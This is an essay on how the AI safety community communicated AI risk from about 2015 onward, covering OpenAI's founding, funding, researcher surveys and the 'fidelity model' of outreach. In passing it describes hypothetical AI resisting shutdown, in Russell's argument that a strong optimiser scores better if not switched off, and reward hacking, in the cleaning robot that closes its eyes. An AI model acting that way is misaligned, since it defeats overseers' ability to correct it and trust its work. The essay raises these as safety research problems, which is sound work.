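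By 2017 the complaint had moved from OpenAI's openness to its existence. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that if OpenAI's research leads towards superintelligence, it turns DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race. If the research leads nowhere near superintelligence, which the author thought more likely, OpenAI draws money and talent away from people working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, and secured a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. The grant exceeded Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and a safety centre at Berkeley combined. The author had talked to many people in the field and found nobody willing to defend the original idea of OpenAI as their own opinion.

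Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI was a clear example of the "inside game." According to the post, its motive was to gain influence, since it did not think OpenAI was short of money.

### Whether the warnings motivated the founders

The warnings motivated OpenAI's founders, at least in part. Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, and both met Bostrom at least once in 2015, according to a commenter on the *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*. The founders also discussed safety at length in private emails, where they had no audience to impress. In November 2015 Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Founders who only wanted to beat Google would be unlikely to propose such a restriction.

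Yudkowsky's own role is harder to establish. Altman and Musk's emails planning the laboratory do not mention him, though his ideas could have reached Altman through Bostrom's book, Musk or conversation. Altman is a good witness to his own motives, but his remark is weaker evidence than testimony because it was a tweet that also teased Yudkowsky, by then one of OpenAI's fiercest critics.

Without Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings, Google would probably still have bought DeepMind, since Facebook was bidding too, and Musk would still have lost a company he wanted to a friend he was starting to distrust. One commenter on the emails argues that men like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so Musk would have found some other reason to step in. This is plausible as a description of their temperament, but Musk came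 to see AGI as the most important thing because of the warnings. Without them, he and Altman might have started an AI company eventually, but probably not a nonprofit devoted to AGI in 2015, when there was no obvious way to make money from it.

The founders also absorbed one part of the warning better than the other. In their emails, they write mostly about the danger that Hassabis or Google will control a supremely powerful machine, and much less about the possibility that nobody will control it. Alexander noticed the same emphasis in their interviews. The theory of attention hazards predicts this pattern.

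### Whether the warnings brought in money

DeepMind needed its first investors more than any later ones. Legg recalls in *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, that AGI was "lunatic fringe" around 2010 and that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. Few investors would have financed such a company then, so Thiel's investment may well have been decisive. However, it resulted more from who attended the Summit than from anything said there about extinction.

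By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. That autumn a neural network built by Sutskever and two colleagues won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google hired all three the following spring. From then on, technology companies had ordinary commercial reasons to pay for deep learning (the training of large neural networks), because it could sort photographs, recognise speech and choose advertisements.

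The emails indicate how strong this demand was. In February 2016 Brockman reported that one researcher was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google, and that another was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook. Facebook had verbally offered a member of OpenAI's founding team about $1.25 million a year. At OpenAI, each member of that team received $275,000, plus some Y Combinator stock. People who worried about AI had not created this market, and it would have continued without them. But the difference in pay suggests that OpenAI's mission was worth a lot of money to it, because some researchers accepted much less than they could have earned elsewhere. Altman thought they were "all motivated by the mission".

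Donations to OpenAI fell far short of the announced billion. OpenAI (2024) says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, while OPB gives Musk's total as $38 million. Much of this money, including Open Philanthropy's grant, traces back to the warnings, but the amount was modest by industry standards. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, a discount larger than Musk's total donations. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to promote its cloud services in return. This condition made Musk feel "nauseous," and Microsoft then agreed to drop it.

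The large sums came later, from companies with a product to sell. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Google funded DeepMind, which has, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), "a parent company that prints cash". People who feared AI paid for a crucial early stage at both laboratories, and companies paid for nearly everything after that. The early money may still have mattered a great deal, because without it there might have been no OpenAI for Microsoft to invest in.

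### Whether the warnings brought AGI forward

OpenAI probably did speed up the race. According to *Book review*, DeepMind's leaders looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force, underestimated around 2019 how much neural networks improve with size, and fell behind for a while. OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to release something similar. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months after the release, Hassabis told him that this was "wartime".

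No one knows how much time this saved. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and Google had the computers and staff to build larger versions. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved a few years later, or it might have kept the technology inside its search engine for longer. Anthropic came out of OpenAI, so its history doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI. Legg said in 2022 that he had always felt there was about a 50% chance of AGI by around 2030, and he had been making such predictions for more than 20 years. If he was right to expect AGI around then before either laboratory existed, its arrival may depend less on particular founders than this history implies, but his forecast won't count for much unless AGI arrives near that date.

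The size of the effect also depends on the earlier steps in the causal chain. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 60% chance that nobody would have started a laboratory like OpenAI without the warnings, and that OpenAI brought AGI forward by two years. The warnings would then have brought AGI forward by 1.2 years in expectation. If Google would have done the same work within six months, the figure falls to about four months. Neither estimate supports Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. For that to be true, his influence would have to exceed that of the people who invented the methods, designed the chips and paid for both. OpenAI's founders could not predict its influence. In December 2018 Musk put the probability that it would be relevant at 0% and wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis.

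A commenter on *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion of whether warnings hasten AGI, argues that market forces will eventually produce AGI if it is possible at all, so the choice is between AGI without a warning and AGI somewhat sooner with one. This is a reasonable defence of the warnings, provided that people used them to prepare. Losing a year would be worthwhile, for example, if the warnings drew in researchers who learned how to make AI safe.

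Others point out that if nobody at the top of the field had ever heard of AI risk, the leading developer might have been a bank or an advertising company with no interest in safety. DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers from early on, and Altman and Hassabis have both talked about the danger in public. Competition still pushed both companies to move faster. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because much of the book describes Altman and Musk starting one for personal reasons unrelated to China.

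### Who had heard the warnings

The public played little part in these events, although people cite OpenAI as a reason not to alarm the public. Thiel met DeepMind's founders through a conference and a party at his own house. Tallinn's concern came from direct contact with the Singularity Institute. Musk read Bostrom's book, had a conversation at his factory and spent long evenings with a co-founder of Google. Altman read the same book and met its author. These were wealthy or well-connected people whom the quiet norm allowed its followers to approach, and members of the community had deliberately cultivated several of them.

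The episode is therefore better evidence against persuading elites than against public outreach. Frightened voters could not have started a laboratory, but they could have demanded laws, and that demand might have been useful in 2015. Altman promised Musk in his first email that they would "aggressively support all regulation", but there was almost no regulation at the time, so the promise committed them to little.

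Defenders of the quiet norm can answer that publicity helped to reach men like Musk and Thiel. Anyone could attend the Summit or buy *Superintelligence*, and a television campaign in 2014 would have reached every ambitious founder in Silicon Valley along with everybody else. Mass outreach could not have brought its benefits without some of the same danger. But men like Musk and Thiel were already going to the conferences and reading the books. More publicity would have added few people of that kind and a great many who could not build AGI, so its extra risk was probably smaller than the story suggests.

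A public campaign in 2015 might not have restrained anyone. People might have ignored it or drawn the same conclusion as Altman. Musk had wanted ordinary people to root for OpenAI, and a frightened public could easily have done so after hearing about a charity set up to build AI safely, with a billion dollars and a famous founder.

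## 2015 to 2022: winning over credentialed researchers first

While Musk and Altman were planning OpenAI, most of the AI safety community was doing the slower work of persuading AI researchers to take the danger seriously, and was content to leave the public until later. The press reaction to the celebrity warnings had shown why researchers mattered. A journalist who doubted Musk or Hawking could call someone who built AI systems and get a quotation comparing worry about AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. A minister's adviser would presumably have called the same people.

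Followers of the strategy restated the worry as technical problems that a researcher could work on without believing in superintelligence. They looked for respected academics who would say in their own words that the problems were real, and they funded projects and students so that the subject would acquire papers, workshops and eventually professors. Once the field had accepted the concern, they expected the experts whom journalists and officials consulted to pass it on. This account is partly a reconstruction from what people funded and published, because nobody seems to have written down the whole plan in this form at the time.

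Even MIRI moved in this direction. Nate Soares, who became its executive director in June 2015, told effective altruists that month that the biggest change would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". When researchers rejected parts of the argument, his default response was to publish papers and attend conferences. He did not know how long their interest would last, and his expectations for the next five years ranged from a fad that had passed to billions of dollars flowing into the field. In the same session he named policy work and international coordination as the most neglected part of the problem, and persuading researchers first did little about either.

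### Stuart Russell's version of the argument

Russell was well placed to make the case because he had co-written the textbook most students learned AI from. He began raising the subject in 2013, on a panel at one of the main AI conferences.

His argument starts from an AI system that chooses whatever actions score best on the objective it was given, and it doesn't require malice, consciousness or robots. Suppose the state of the world depends on n quantities and the objective mentions only k of them. The system will push any of the other n − k to an extreme if that raises its score even slightly. A car whose only objective is to reach the airport quickly will ignore speed limits, pedestrians and the passenger's comfort, because the objective doesn't include them. A weak optimiser does little damage because it can't find the extreme solutions, but a strong one can, and it may also find that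 it scores better if nobody switches it off.

Russell's argument was close to what Bostrom and MIRI had been saying, but he put it in engineers' terms. Engineers who tune control systems have seen them exploit something the designer forgot to specify. Russell asked these engineers to imagine the same fault in a much more capable machine, so they had fewer unfamiliar ideas to accept.

In August 2016 Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Its main idea was that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. That uncertainty would give the machine a reason to let people correct it.

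Russell had less influence over his colleagues than outsiders might have assumed. Neural networks were taking over the field, and some researchers who worked on them dismissed him as representing "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that predated machine learning's rise in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the pioneers whom younger researchers admired, were still playing down the danger.

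### Letters, grants and a list of problems

FLI's open letter of January 2015 was easy to sign because the accompanying research priorities ranged from unemployment and the law on self-driving cars to the control of superintelligence, and a signature could mean concern about any of these. In July, FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, using mostly Musk's donation and some money from Open Philanthropy. For the first time, an academic with no connection to MIRI or Oxford could get a grant to work on AI safety.

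Critics still said that no real AI researcher was worried. In May 2015 Scott Alexander answered them with a list of some who were, including Russell, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. Alexander also thought the two sides barely disagreed about what to do, since both wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem and neither wanted panic or a ban on research. This argument worked to calm the quarrel only while nobody was asking for more than a few bright people. The two sides still disagreed enormously about how likely a catastrophe was.

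The most successful attempt to restate the worry was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that a clear description in English would be enough to get researchers working on the problem. The paper was that description. Its running example is a cleaning robot:

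- The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may learn to close its eyes.
- It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from limited supervision.
- It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

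Each problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a small version of something that worried Bostrom. A robot that closes its eyes and a superintelligence that paralyses people's faces into smiles have both satisfied their instructions in a way nobody wanted. The paper explicitly set aside extreme scenarios because people could discuss accidents productively without them. The first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference took place the same year. A graduate student could now work on the closed-eyes problem, which became known as reward hacking, without having to discuss extreme scenarios with a supervisor.

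FLI then sought agreement on existential risk as well. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, it adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted on it. One principle was that catastrophic or existential risks deserve planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Another called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever all signed, although OpenAI existed largely because Musk did not want Hassabis to win the competition to build advanced AI. The principles showed that respectable researchers could say more in public about AI risk than they could in 2014, but had no visible effect on that competition.

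### Open Philanthropy's reasoning

Holden Karnofsky made the risks of advanced AI one of Open Philanthropy's main priorities in 2016. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how few people worked on them and whether money would help, and he believed AI risk did well on all three. Hardly any technical researchers were working on it, and a funder could pay for new research posts.

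This was largely the advice he had given MIRI in 2013, and now he had the money to follow it himself. Besides Russell's centre, Open Philanthropy supported other academics and, from 2018, paid fellowships to doctoral students in machine learning. But its largest AI grant up to that time, made in 2017, was the $30 million for OpenAI that secured Karnofsky's seat on the board. Its strategy for winning over academics thus also involved getting close to companies from early on.

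### Persuading researchers directly

Most of these efforts relied on concern spreading from one researcher to another. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, took a more direct approach by interviewing 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at a leading conference. Gates presented the main arguments for AI risk, which many of them had not encountered in any detail, and asked what they thought. About half of those who replied to a follow-up some months later said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but far fewer had done anything differently at work.

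That is encouraging for an hour's conversation, though people who agree to such an interview are probably more open-minded than most and may be polite to the interviewer afterwards. It is also a slow way to persuade a profession. At an hour each, one person would need about ten working years to talk to 20,000 authors.

In 2022, Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, said he thought concern had not spread by itself because researchers who became worried usually didn't tell their colleagues. In his view, AGI sounded like science fiction, and they did not want to seem weird. Colleagues might also take the worry as an attack on their field. Scientists also had little practice at choosing or avoiding research because of its effects decades later, so anyone who wanted to do this had no respectable role to play. Bensinger thought a common explanation, that researchers failed to understand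 the argument because it threatened their salaries, was only a small part of the story, since they could have talked about AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning.

He also noticed that researchers faced conflicting pressures. They had to describe AI as important to explain why their work mattered, but play it down to sound serious. Many avoided the conflict by talking vaguely about the distant future.

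If Bensinger was right, the strategy depended on respected people speaking up while everyone waited for someone else to make it respectable. He wanted people to say bluntly what they thought, to widen the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. The community's habit of careful, moderate language did the opposite, because it confirmed that scientists had to be careful about the subject.

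### What the surveys of researchers found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. These surveys are the best evidence on whether the strategy worked. They also became part of the strategy, because journalists could quote a number from them when somebody claimed no expert was worried.

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that outcome was 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Later editions of the survey also included a more direct question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment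 of the human species", which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full.

| When researchers answered | Where they had published | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and 5% for extinction or disempowerment |
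| December 2024 | Six conferences and journals | 1,580 | 10% | 10% for extinction or disempowerment |

The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, when its answers were more than 18 months old. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. It received 2,052 replies and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

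The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few move from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the extinction question that it used in 2024, 51% of respondents had given at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. In 2023, AI Impacts had found that between a third and a half gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

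The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the December 2024 answers, a quarter put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concluded in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything.

### Whether the respondents were typical

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and they may have been less worried than those who did. When Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the 2023 results to effective altruists, one reader objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey. If 15% of researchers reply and half of those put the risk at 5% or more, the survey directly shows this view among only 7.5% of the people invited. Applying the result to everyone else assumes that they think similarly.

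Self-selection can distort such results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience, who had chosen to come and hear about the subject, answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

Grace answered the objection at length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants regardless of their views. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so the questions about extinction drove few people away. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, so it is very hard to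 attribute the headline figure to worried people choosing to take part in large numbers.

The figure is still rough. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% from a similar question. Wording can change the answers even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of asking when machines will be able to do people's work produced medians about 69 years apart. The same review suggests that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

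### Whether the strategy changed researchers' minds

The 2016 and 2022 surveys are the most relevant here because they span nearly the whole period in which the community concentrated on researchers, and the second closed before ChatGPT's release. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both, so it did not change over six years of letters, grants, workshops and principles.

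Grace's defence of the 5% also makes the figure weaker evidence of persuasion. If people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what sensible people say about a strange danger they can't rule out, even if nobody has persuaded them. The field also grew enormously between the surveys, so many of the people who answered in 2022 were still at school or university in 2016, and the median could have stayed steady even if some older researchers were persuaded.

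Researchers' attitudes to safety research changed much more. In 2016, 47% thought that the field should give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which surveyed a different sample, also before ChatGPT, reported 68%. AI Impacts found 72% in December 2024. But the 2021 survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which hardly anyone would oppose. The two results are consistent, because the strategy had offered researchers a way to work on safety without worrying about extinction, and many seem to have accepted it.

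Portfolio reports a similar pattern among the December 2024 respondents. About 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. On the pace of development, 34% preferred faster progress and 34% slower. In another survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is consistent with the 5% or 10%, because a person can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

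Even a large rise in concern would not have shown that the strategy worked, because AI was also improving and researchers noticed. In 2016 their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2061. That date moved only to 2059 by 2022, then to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Someone who expects such machines 17 years sooner has a new reason to worry, even without any contact with the safety community. The public warnings of 2023, including a statement on extinction that many leading researchers signed, also reached the respondents. Separating these influences would have required comparing researchers who had encountered the community's efforts with similar ones who had not, and nobody did so on any significant scale.

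By about 2016, Bengio had moved from dismissing the concern to thinking that a few people should study it, which is what the strategy was meant to achieve. He became one of the most prominent people warning of extinction only after ChatGPT's release, and he has explained that AI's capabilities arrived sooner than he expected. The earlier arguments may have made him readier to draw that conclusion, but he seems to have been persuaded mostly by AI's progress.

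The idea of an intelligence explosion became respectable enough for AI researchers to debate at their own conferences, though many still reject it. In 2016, half of survey respondents thought the argument for it was probably wrong, and only 29% thought it was probably right. A decade later, one of the largest machine-learning conferences had a workshop on AI that improves itself, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

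### What the strategy cost

The first drawback of this approach was that it took a long time. A student who began a doctorate at Russell's centre in 2017 would normally have finished around 2022 and needed several more years to become a professor whom a minister might consult. This pace made sense if AGI was 40 years away, as most researchers then believed, but much less so for people who thought there was a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If it did arrive that soon, persuading researchers would have taken up a good part of the available time.

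AI safety research eventually became respectable among academics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now describes safety research as an extremely popular topic among students. The change coincided with AI becoming obviously powerful, so it is hard to know how much credit the earlier work deserves.

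People also censored themselves. Anyone who wanted to sound reasonable to sceptical academics had a reason to talk about robustness and leave out extinction, as Bostrom had done in front of AI researchers at the Royal Society. Leaving it out gave the sceptics less reason to think that anybody was seriously alarmed. No one has measured how common this was. Bensinger was describing his impressions, and self-censorship can look the same as ordinary tact.

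The habit lasted after people had gained influence. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but voice fear in private, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was describing companies, which have commercial reasons to sound sensible, so his account is weak evidence of what academics did in 2016.

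Over time the community came to depend on AI companies for its scientific standing, because researchers gain authority by working on the best systems, and from about 2018 companies increasingly owned those systems. At first this seemed to work well. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from its commercial side. Then, from around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers learned not to start projects they might not be able to publish.

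Most researchers who avoided the companies did not join universities either. They set up non-profits and published online, and much of their money came from Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons such researchers gave him for not publishing at mainstream conferences, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

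## From 2016: fear that the message would be distorted

Academic papers also appealed to the AI safety community because they leave room for qualifications, which newspapers tend to cut. By 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism had based its publicity policy on a similar preference. The policy covered effective altruism as a whole, but it influenced many of the people deciding how to explain AI risk.

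### The fidelity model

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) set out the Centre's reasoning. Fidelity is how much of an idea's content and qualifications survives as the idea passes from person to person. Vaughan thought the press distorted effective altruism much as players in the children's game of telephone distort a message by whispering it down a line.

In this model, fidelity depends on how many ideas a speaker can cover, how much detail each one gets, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker can notice misunderstandings and adjust. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four. A long personal conversation or a multi-day conference does well on all of them.

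Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. One early promoter had written a 15-page philosophy paper about it and another a 100-page thesis, but newspapers ran headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan also worried that people who heard a crude version and disliked it might be harder to win over later, so a campaign could gain members this year and still reduce the number who ever join.

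The Centre therefore put less effort into mass media and more into books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. It also sought more academic credibility, partly because it thought universities spread ideas faithfully.

Vaughan did not discuss AI risk, but the model seemed to fit it even better than earning to give, because the inferential distance was greater and the press had already sensationalized the subject with stories about demons and robots. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* says that effective altruists widely reference the model. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* applies it to work on AI. It welcomes the Chinese translations of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's popular book about AI, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, but still considers it wise to avoid "broad-based, low-fidelity outreach".

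### What happens to a warning as people retell it

As an illustration, if each retelling of an argument kept 80% of its remaining qualifications, about a third would be left after five retellings and about a tenth after ten.

This arithmetic favours conversation less than it seems to, because conversation spreads ideas slowly. Suppose everyone who hears an idea explains it to ten others, and each conversation keeps 90% of the qualifications. Reaching a million people takes six rounds, and the last of them hear about 53% of the qualifications. A newspaper article that kept only half would give a million readers nearly as much in one step. Conversation is clearly better for a movement that wants a few hundred well-informed members, as the Centre roughly did, but its advantage is much less clear for a message that everyone needs to hear.

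*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) measured how a real warning changes as people retell it. The researchers formed 15 chains, most with about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. That person then discussed triclosan face to face with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers set no time limit on the conversations, transcribed them and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

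Most of the content disappeared. In a chain that the researchers present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second person passed on 13, and three reached the end, all distorted. Across all the chains, the losses were heaviest in the first two steps and then settled at about 20% a step, the same rate as in the illustration above. The chains also diverged in topic, with one ending up on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

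As people passed the message on, the alarm lasted longer than the facts. In the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements remained at the tenth position, but only 11% of the positive ones. Listeners shifted their view of the danger towards the tone of what they had heard. People who ended up more worried tended to pass on a more worrying version, although this link was weak.

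The researchers then simulated longer chains and found that the message usually came to match the group's existing opinion. A neutral message became alarming among people who were already worried and reassuring among people who were not. If messages about AI risk change in the same way, a careful warning would turn into panic in one circle of friends and a joke about killer robots in another.

Later chains on subjects such as nuclear power and food additives gave cautious people more reason to worry. The messages became most negative on the most dreaded subject, and showing people the original information again did not undo the bias. Knowing something about the subject did reduce the bias, which is a reason to inform people widely before they hear the rumours.

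These experiments support the Centre's premise that warnings lose their content as they spread, but they give much less support to its conclusion. The content was lost in open, unhurried, face-to-face conversation, which Vaughan had rated among the most faithful channels. An expert would have explained triclosan better than someone who had heard of it ten minutes earlier, but any movement that grows by conversation soon depends on newcomers to pass the message on. A book stays the same however many people read it, so the surest way to prevent these losses is to put a good text directly in front of as many readers as possible, which is a form of mass outreach.

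Moussaïd and colleagues did not compare conversation with newspapers or television, so their results don't show which distorts a message more. Their participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand and had little reason to care about it. They were also retelling what they remembered, whereas someone who hears about AI risk from a friend can look it up. The researchers counted pieces of information, not qualifications, which may be lost faster or slower than other content.

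According to Innovations Report's *Risk Perception*, the researchers called for open and transparent communication of the evidence, and one of them, Wolfgang Gaissmaier, warned against both false reassurance and scaremongering.

### First impressions and lost options

Effective altruists feared that a distorted message would persist, doing more damage than a brief misunderstanding. Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, called this risk "lock in". Articles and websites stay online for years, and first impressions are hard to change, so Todd thought it worth delaying broad outreach until the message was right. The post was mainly about China, where a bad start might also attract censorship.

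Benjamin Todd had learned this from experience as a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2018) sets out the organisation's advice on avoiding such mistakes. In a later version of the article, 80,000 Hours admits that it promoted earning to give for "some easy publicity" when it was not confident that this was the best option. Many people still think earning to give is its top recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary. The correction lost its qualifications too, and Max Dalton told a London conference of effective altruists in 2018 that "everyone should earn to give" was turning into "no one should".

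The episode is decent evidence that first impressions last. It is weaker evidence for the fidelity model, because 80,000 Hours had chosen to promote an idea it was unsure about, and using a more faithful channel would not have fixed that mistake.

Schubert and Garfinkel gave the general argument for delay in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017). When people are unsure which strategy is best and expect to learn more, they have a reason to put off choices they could not undo. Schubert and Garfinkel treat reversibility as a matter of degree, so a decision is less reversible the more it would take to undo it. Just as it is much easier to dye a white cloth black than to make it white again, a small movement can grow later, but a large one can hardly shrink without damage.

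They also pointed out that a movement which keeps getting the chance to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually. A 5% chance of taking it each year, for example, adds up to about 64% over 20 years. They concluded that effective altruists should decide carefully whether they wanted that outcome. If somebody was bound to warn the public about AI risk sooner or later, this was also a reason to have a good version of the warning ready.

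One reader complained that the title of their article was close to a tautology. Almost everyone agrees that irreversible decisions deserve care, but it is hard to tell which decisions are irreversible. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) reported hearing the argument for preserving option value fairly often, and making it too, but thought it usually needed qualifying. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and some effects fade once people stop sustaining them.

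Delay also helps only if people use the time to learn. Schubert and Garfinkel suggested researching a strategy or testing it on a small scale first. Five years later, in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) complained that the Centre's policy still rested on anecdotes and, as far as Arepo knew, had received no further public discussion. Arepo proposed trying a more relaxed policy in languages with few speakers, where a mistake would do less harm.

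80,000 Hours applied these worries to AI directly. When it announced the 2018 article, it warned that the first people to work on a neglected problem disproportionately influence the field's reputation and who joins it. The later version suggests that AI policy and strategy might be "the very riskiest" area 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and progress depends on coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

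Its examples, however, involve people failing to persuade the kinds of audience that the quiet norm told its followers to approach, rather than the public. One is a fundraiser who visits every sympathetic millionaire before thinking through the obvious objections, and so makes them less receptive to the next fundraiser. Another is Ignaz Semmelweis, who discovered in the 1840s that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, but quarrelled with his colleagues and came to be regarded as a crank.

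80,000 Hours also warned against perfectionism. It expected that cautious people, who least needed its advice to be careful, would be the ones to follow it. If that happened, the advice will have made the average public statement about AI risk worse, because a smaller share of statements would have come from careful people.

### Concern for the wrong reasons

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in November 2022 that distortion matters most if it leads people to demand the wrong things. He was commenting on *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), a LessWrong post that urged more alignment researchers to work on delaying dangerous AI, partly by persuading the people who were building it.

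Shah had asked at least 19 people to make the case to him for working on alignment. Only two gave an argument that he did not consider clearly flawed, and one of those argued only that the worry was speculative but deserved investigation. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could, and people often could not explain why a much larger version would behave differently. Another commenter, LawrenceC, had tried something similar and found that people often misquoted the research literature.

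Shah thought the trouble with flawed arguments was that they might still persuade people. Wrong arguments lead to wrong beliefs, which lead to useless solutions. For example, people who think AI is dangerous because it is unreliable may agree to keep it away from nuclear weapons but ignore general-purpose systems, since nobody is using those for anything so critical. He did not want his case for outreach to depend on a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" that happened to slow AI down.

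The agreement that Biden and Xi reached two years later, which covered nuclear weapons but not the power of AI systems, closely resembles Shah's example. The resemblance does not prove that bad arguments led to the agreement, because the agreement is sensible in itself and governments more readily give up things they had no wish to do.

Shah's test was limited because he was the only judge, set a high standard, and assessed only 19 people. One researcher replied that people had never practised making the case and might be able to learn in one to three months. The result is also a problem for the fidelity model. Shah does not describe the 19, but people willing to argue for alignment research with a DeepMind researcher had probably learned about it from long essays and conversations with colleagues. If so, the channels the model favours had produced very few people who could explain the problem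 well.

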